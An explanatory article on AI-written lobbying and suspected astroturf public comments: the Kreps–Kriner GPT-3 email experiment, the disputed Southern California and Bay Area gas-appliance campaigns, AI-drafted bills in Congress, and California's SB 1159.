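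Nay thinks AI could make lobbying cheaper for nonprofits and individuals, and so "democratize" some kinds of influence. In January 2023, Sanders and Schneier also hoped that AI might give lobbying power to people who have none, but they expected the powerful to gain more. In an October 2025 article listed on AI Frontiers' page *Nathan E. Sanders*, they argue that AI could learn a person's views and engage in politics on that person's behalf. They think this could make government more representative, as long as it does not erode people's democratic instincts.

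Such a proxy would itself be a form of AI lobbying, with far more users than any company's letter-writing system. If it reported people's views accurately, legislators would know more about what citizens want, and law would become a better record of it. But if millions of proxies shared a bias, they could cause the slow drift that Nay described.

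## Evidence from legislators, regulators and real campaigns

In 2020, more than two years before Nay's paper, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 advocacy emails to about 7,200 US state legislators as an experiment. Students had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, had written the rest. Kreps and Kriner reported in 2023 that legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones.

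### What the email experiment measured

For the study described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduate research assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each issue, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on those letters to write new ones. A computer program alternated between sending human-written and AI-written emails, and each legislator received between four and five on average.

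The researchers treated a reply as a sign that the email was credible, reasoning that a busy office would ignore a message that looked robotic or made no sense and would answer one that seemed to come from a real constituent. Other researchers had used reply rates in a similar way to test whether legislators discriminate against people with Hispanic, Black or Muslim names.

Kreps and Kriner put the overall difference in reply rates at "just 2%", meaning two percentage points. The AI-written emails got about eight replies for every nine that the students' emails got. If half the emails were AI-written, the difference is roughly 300 replies, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some offices must have noticed something wrong with GPT-3's emails, but most offices that answered constituents' mail answered these too.

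The whole gap came from policing, reproductive rights and taxes, where the AI-written emails did about four points worse. On gun control and health care the two rates were almost identical, and on education GPT-3 did slightly better, though that could easily be chance. Kreps and Kriner do not explain why the results differed by issue. Writing quality doesn't obviously explain it, since the rates were almost identical on gun control even though GPT-3 had particular trouble writing consistent right-wing letters about guns.

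Some mistakes were easy to spot. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father, and at least one legislator found this suspicious. Kreps and Kriner point out that a campaign would need people to catch such errors, which would reduce the labour saved by using AI. These errors were a better defence in 2020 than they are now, because newer models make fewer of them, as Kreps and Kriner expected.

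A reply is not evidence of a changed vote, because legislators' offices answer people they disagree with, and a polite answer commits them to nothing. The experiment did not measure whether any legislators voted differently or changed their view of what the district wanted. It also did not imitate a real campaign, which would send an office hundreds of messages on the same side of one question. Research assistants wrote the human emails, so the 17.3% is not a reply rate for genuine constituents.

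The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI-written mail can pass as a constituent's, but only weak evidence that such mail influences legislators. The researchers chose every issue and position, so it doesn't test whether those choices could gradually shift from people to AI.

However, passing as a constituent may be enough for some purposes. A message has to make a policy look attractive to persuade a voter, but a letter to a legislator can work just by convincing the office that voters care.

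Older methods of faking public opinion were easier to detect. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which limited how internet providers could treat different kinds of traffic. An organised campaign produced more than 8 million of them, and one college student on the other side used a script to submit 7 million. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of them. A language model can word each message differently, so officials can no longer rely on finding duplicates.

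Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators could rely more on polls and town meetings, and perhaps on software that detects AI-written text. Researchers had reported that such software could be close to 90% accurate, but even then it could wrongly flag many human-written letters. If an office received 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by AI, and the software classified about 90% of each kind correctly, it would flag about 90 AI-written letters and 90 human-written ones.

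Officials might instead start to distrust all their mail. Real constituents could then lose influence even if no AI-written letter ever changed an official's mind. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, discuss this kind of indirect effect, including what happens when people know that AI might have written a message.

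### The South Coast gas-appliance rules

The largest recent dispute over suspicious public comments began in Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales by 2027 to 90% by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

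Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology also ran the investigation, under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline overstates the findings, because the reporters could not establish how the campaign had used AI.

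Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas). SoCalGas opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or what it cost. He said the district had done a poor job of telling people how much the rules would cost them, and that CiviClick had made it easy for them to object.

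This campaign, the most prominent example of AI lobbying, may not have involved AI. CiviClick's founder and chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in it, Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (March 2026), though he confirmed that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, does not believe the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* (June 2026) reported that the district examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails.

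It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to send anything. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If about one in 25 of them had responded, the campaign could have produced 20,000 messages without forging any. But when district staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, only five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

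Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%. They were not random, because 167 people never replied, and someone surprised by the question might have been especially likely to answer. The three denials are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how widespread the problem was.

Staff also found several messages that came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and an email that thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. That last mistake resembles Nay's first Alkermes letter and suggests that nobody checked the email properly before it went out, which gives some support to Nay's view that cheap messages will get little supervision. But the campaign as a whole pushed for what Klink wanted. If AI did write the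 emails, it made human influence cheaper rather than causing a slow drift away from human intentions.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. In a sponsored magazine article in August 2025, Klink said the platform had "made the ultimate difference", a claim that both he and CiviClick had a commercial reason to make. When the newspaper approached him later, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

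The board also faced a lot of other pressure. A coalition that included SoCalGas had weakened and delayed the rules before the vote, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents who joined were worried about costs. One changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the result, so the emails could have changed the outcome. But none of this reporting identifies a board member who voted no because of them.

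### Similar disputes elsewhere

A smaller dispute of the same kind arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the regional air regulator was considering whether to delay a rule that would gradually replace gas water heaters with electric ones. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 emails sent to the regulator's board through Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI. According to the Sierra Club (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, said the letter in his name was forged.

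Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that an advocacy group called the Bay Area Council paid the software company. Lobbying disclosures showed that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Takemura dates the emails to 2025, so the payment came after them and is poor evidence that Chevron financed them. In spring 2026, the regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. The misuse of names is well supported, but the use of AI to write the letters is still an allegation based mainly on the platform's advertising.

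In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation of the South Coast emails had yet begun.

CiviClick also faced complaints in North Carolina, where it produced emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners answered what they took to be messages from constituents. Kreps and Kriner counted a reply as evidence that an email had fooled its reader, but in this case replying also led the commissioners to learn that those people had not sent the emails.

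The Ohio case has no established connection with AI. Doug Herling, a vice president at Open Road Renewables, found that at least 34 comments opposing the company's proposed 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County had apparently false names or addresses. Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) says reporters could match only one of the 34 names to its stated town, and their message to that person bounced. After Herling removed false, anonymous and duplicate comments, more than 78% of the remaining commenters supported the project, though only 44% did in the three townships where the company planned to build.

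The Ohio Power Siting Board refused the permit in March 2026. Kowalski reported in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but said substantial opposition existed without them, and that it gave great weight to local governments' objections. One person could write 34 comments by hand in an afternoon. The case is a reason not to assume that AI wrote a false comment or that the comment decided the outcome.

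### AI-drafted bills in Congress

The evidence that people used AI is stronger inside Congress. On August 17, 2026, Owen Dahlkamp reported in Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were drafting legislation with Claude and ChatGPT. He interviewed eight current and former officials, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The drafts go to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers put members' proposals into legal language.

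The chatbot-written drafts contain wrong terms, incorrect citations and other mistakes, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. One of Dahlkamp's anonymous sources said that House lawyers spend longer fixing the drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves.

Warren Burke, who heads the office, told the House in 2025 that requests for legislation had risen 72% in two years, Gizmodo reported. That figure covers all requests, however people wrote them, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) places the problem within a much longer decline in Congress's ability to make policy.

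People still decide what these bills are for. But a staff member who types a short request may leave the model to fill in definitions, exemptions, deadlines and penalties, and may not notice all of them. This is closer to slow drift than any of the email campaigns were, because some of those details might reflect nobody's intention. However, the reported mistakes are technical ones, such as wrong citations, which don't move policy in any particular direction, and the House lawyers are catching at least some of them.

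The reports on Congress don't give the number of AI-drafted bills, how many lobbying firms use AI, or how much of those firms' work it does. "Outside groups" could mean large lobbying firms, small charities or both, so these reports don't show whether AI is helping established lobbyists more than everyone else.

### Disclosure rules and California's new law

Federal lobbying disclosure is of limited help with that question. It can show who paid for lobbying, but not whether a person or a model wrote the letters. It also doesn't cover campaigns aimed at regional regulators, like those in California.

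Since 2019, California has required some automated online accounts to identify themselves when they try to influence people about politics or a purchase. That law does not mention AI. After the Los Angeles Times investigation, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill on public participation in government. He argued that officials used to be able to judge how much people cared because writing to an agency took some effort, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero.

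The Assembly passed California's SB 1159 by 74–0, and the Senate approved the final version 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it, and it became Chapter 863 of the Statutes of 2026 on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The law excludes AI systems and other nonhuman entities from the definition of a "person" in several statutes, including those on public records and open meetings. Before the bill passed, Planning Magazine said it would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback.

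The bill's supporters had relied partly on the South Coast emails, although nobody had proved that AI wrote them. Cabaldon's argument for the bill cited at least 20,000 comments that AI may have generated, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1159* (2026). Cities, counties and environmental groups supported the bill, and Oakland Privacy opposed it.

The new definition is clearest when an AI agent submits a comment or requests records on its own behalf, but it is much less helpful when the message carries a resident's name, as the disputed emails in both California campaigns did. The agency still has to find out whether that resident exists and agreed to the message, and the South Coast district got only five replies when it tried. The district has been considering a system that would require human verification for every comment. Plummer worries that such safeguards will also discourage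 real people from taking part.

Some people already use AI to object to housing projects. Planning Magazine describes a British service that takes a user's objection once and automatically sends it to every project under review. The user may know nothing about a particular project, so an official who receives the objection learns a real person's general opinion about housing but very little about what that person thinks of the homes in question.
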